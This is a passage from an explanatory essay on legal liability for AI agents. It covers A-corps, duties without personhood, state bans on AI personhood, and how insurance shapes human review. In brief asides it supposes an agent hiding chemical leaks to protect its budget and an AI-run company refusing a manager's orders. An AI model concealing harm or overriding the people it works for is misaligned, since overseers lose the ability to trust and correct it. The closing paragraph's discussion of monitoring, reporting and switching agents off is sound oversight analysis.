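Arbel and colleagues think damages would make such a company careful. Its AI managers would need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and a court judgment would take those away. Managers would therefore supervise the agents below them, and badly run A-corps would go broke. Heine and Quintavalla, writing about earlier systems, thought legal incentives could work on producers and programmers but not on the AI itself.

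Who is right depends on whether an agent has lasting goals that money can help it achieve. The distributor's current agent probably does not. The distributor could deduct $50,000 from the agent's budget for every leak, but telling the agent to run the hazard check would be simpler. An agent that did care about its budget would have a reason to hide leaks, so penalties would work only if someone could detect the leaks.

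If an A-corp did respond to penalties, it might often refuse the distributor's orders. In the earlier example, the orders that the refusing agent turned away carried an average of about $62,000 in expected harm. An A-corp that earned $1,000 a load and had to pay for leaks would refuse such an order too, even if the manager insisted, since he would be its customer rather than its boss.

Owners could still use an A-corp to shield themselves from liability. If the distributor set one up with $300,000 to dispatch its chemicals, and a leak did $1 million of harm, the victims could collect at most $300,000 unless they could also hold the distributor liable. Arbel and colleagues would let them do so where the owner could reasonably have prevented the harm. The Future of Life Institute, in an essay on legal models for AI, notes that shareholders are already liable for some misconduct, such as knowingly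 giving a company too little money to cover its debts. The lawyer Katherine Forrest told SAN for *States rush to deny AI personhood* that a parent company's liability would depend on whether it had respected the formalities that separate the two companies, and whether the conduct was within the parent's expectations.

The distributor could try the same thing today with an ordinary subsidiary, but the driver could then sue the subsidiary's human managers for their own carelessness. An A-corp might have no human managers to sue.

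### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues would leave the agent without money or rights. The law would only have to treat the agent's acts as its own and impose duties on it. They point out that the law already grants rights without matching duties, since it protects small children, people in comas and even some rivers while expecting little or nothing of them. An AI agent would instead have duties without rights. They acknowledge that enslaved people are the historical precedent for this, and they reject slave codes as a model.

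This proposal does not shift liability to the agent, and developers and users would still fund compensation. A fine would not influence an agent that owns nothing, so the duties would take effect through how the agent is designed. The people responsible for the agent would gain little protection by blaming it, because its breach would not excuse them.

The proposal could help with wrongs that require knowledge or intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, for example, that a court could treat an agent as knowing any information someone gave it for a task. If the order included a safety data sheet with a warning that two products react, the agent would count as knowing they were dangerous together. A court would still need a separate rule to decide who pays.

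Mukherjee and Chang would hold people liable more directly. They would treat an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people who built and used it. The agent's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, and its safeguards would stand in for the care those people took. This requires no new duties for software, but it helps less when everyone involved was careful, since there may be no human fault to find.

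O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that a society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents become economically and socially important. Some American states have tried to settle that question in advance.

### States that have ruled out AI personhood

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Legislators in Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington, Ohio and Missouri have considered others, and the Ohio and Missouri bills would also have made owners responsible for harm.

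AI was not always the main target. Tony Rost, who runs a group called The Harder Problem, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that the Washington bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. The bill lists AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather.

The best argument for the bans is that companies should not be able to shift blame onto their software. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told the Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and told SAN that companies must not push accidents "onto the AI". Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agreed that if programs became legal persons, their builders might deny responsibility for what the programs did.

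Rost shares the concern about liability but thinks the bans settle the question of AI's status too early. None of them expires or provides for a scientific review, and none distinguishes today's systems from future ones. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some inner experience within a decade. He proposes that the laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review. He also points to Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which can advise as the science develops.

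Rost overstates his case when he writes that these laws settle the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal a statute at any time. But repeal takes effort, and a fixed expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the laws without weakening the protection for victims in the meantime.

The bans also conflate whether an AI agent is conscious with whether it can bear liability. A company has no inner experience, yet it can own property and pay damages, so whether an AI agent could do the same does not depend on consciousness. A state that worries only about blame-shifting can forbid it directly, as California did when it barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

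Some proposals might survive a ban on AI personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for personhood, and an A-corp might survive because the legal person would be the company rather than the software that manages it. But other rules could block an A-corp. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, and the Ohio bill would have barred AI systems from managing companies or owning property.

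### Who would still want control?

Heine and Quintavalla observe that the peculium reduced a master's need to monitor his slave. A limited fund would likewise reduce the distributor's need to monitor its agent. In an earlier example, a human review that cost $30,000 a year cut the yearly chance of a $1 million leak from 5% to 1%. If the distributor must pay for all the harm, the review saves it an average of $40,000 a year. If it can lose only the $200,000 in its agent's fund, the review saves it an average of $8,000 a year, so it would drop the review. The review would pay for itself only if the fund held at least $750,000.

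Suppose the law also required insurance for the other $800,000. Without the review, the insurer's expected payments would rise by $32,000 a year. If it raised the premium by that much, the distributor would again save $40,000 by keeping the review. The insurer might instead require the review. Much of the pressure for control would then come from the insurer, though it would still need a way to check that the review took place.

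An agent that lived off its own earnings, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would have no owner whose money was at risk. It would have its own reason to pay for the review, and Salib thinks the law should limit how far a developer could direct it. But he suggests that techniques developed to control AI could help enforce the law against it, and that AI systems might have to report on their activities, as companies do. The state would then need the power to monitor the agent and, in the worst cases, to switch it off, but not to tell it which orders to ship.
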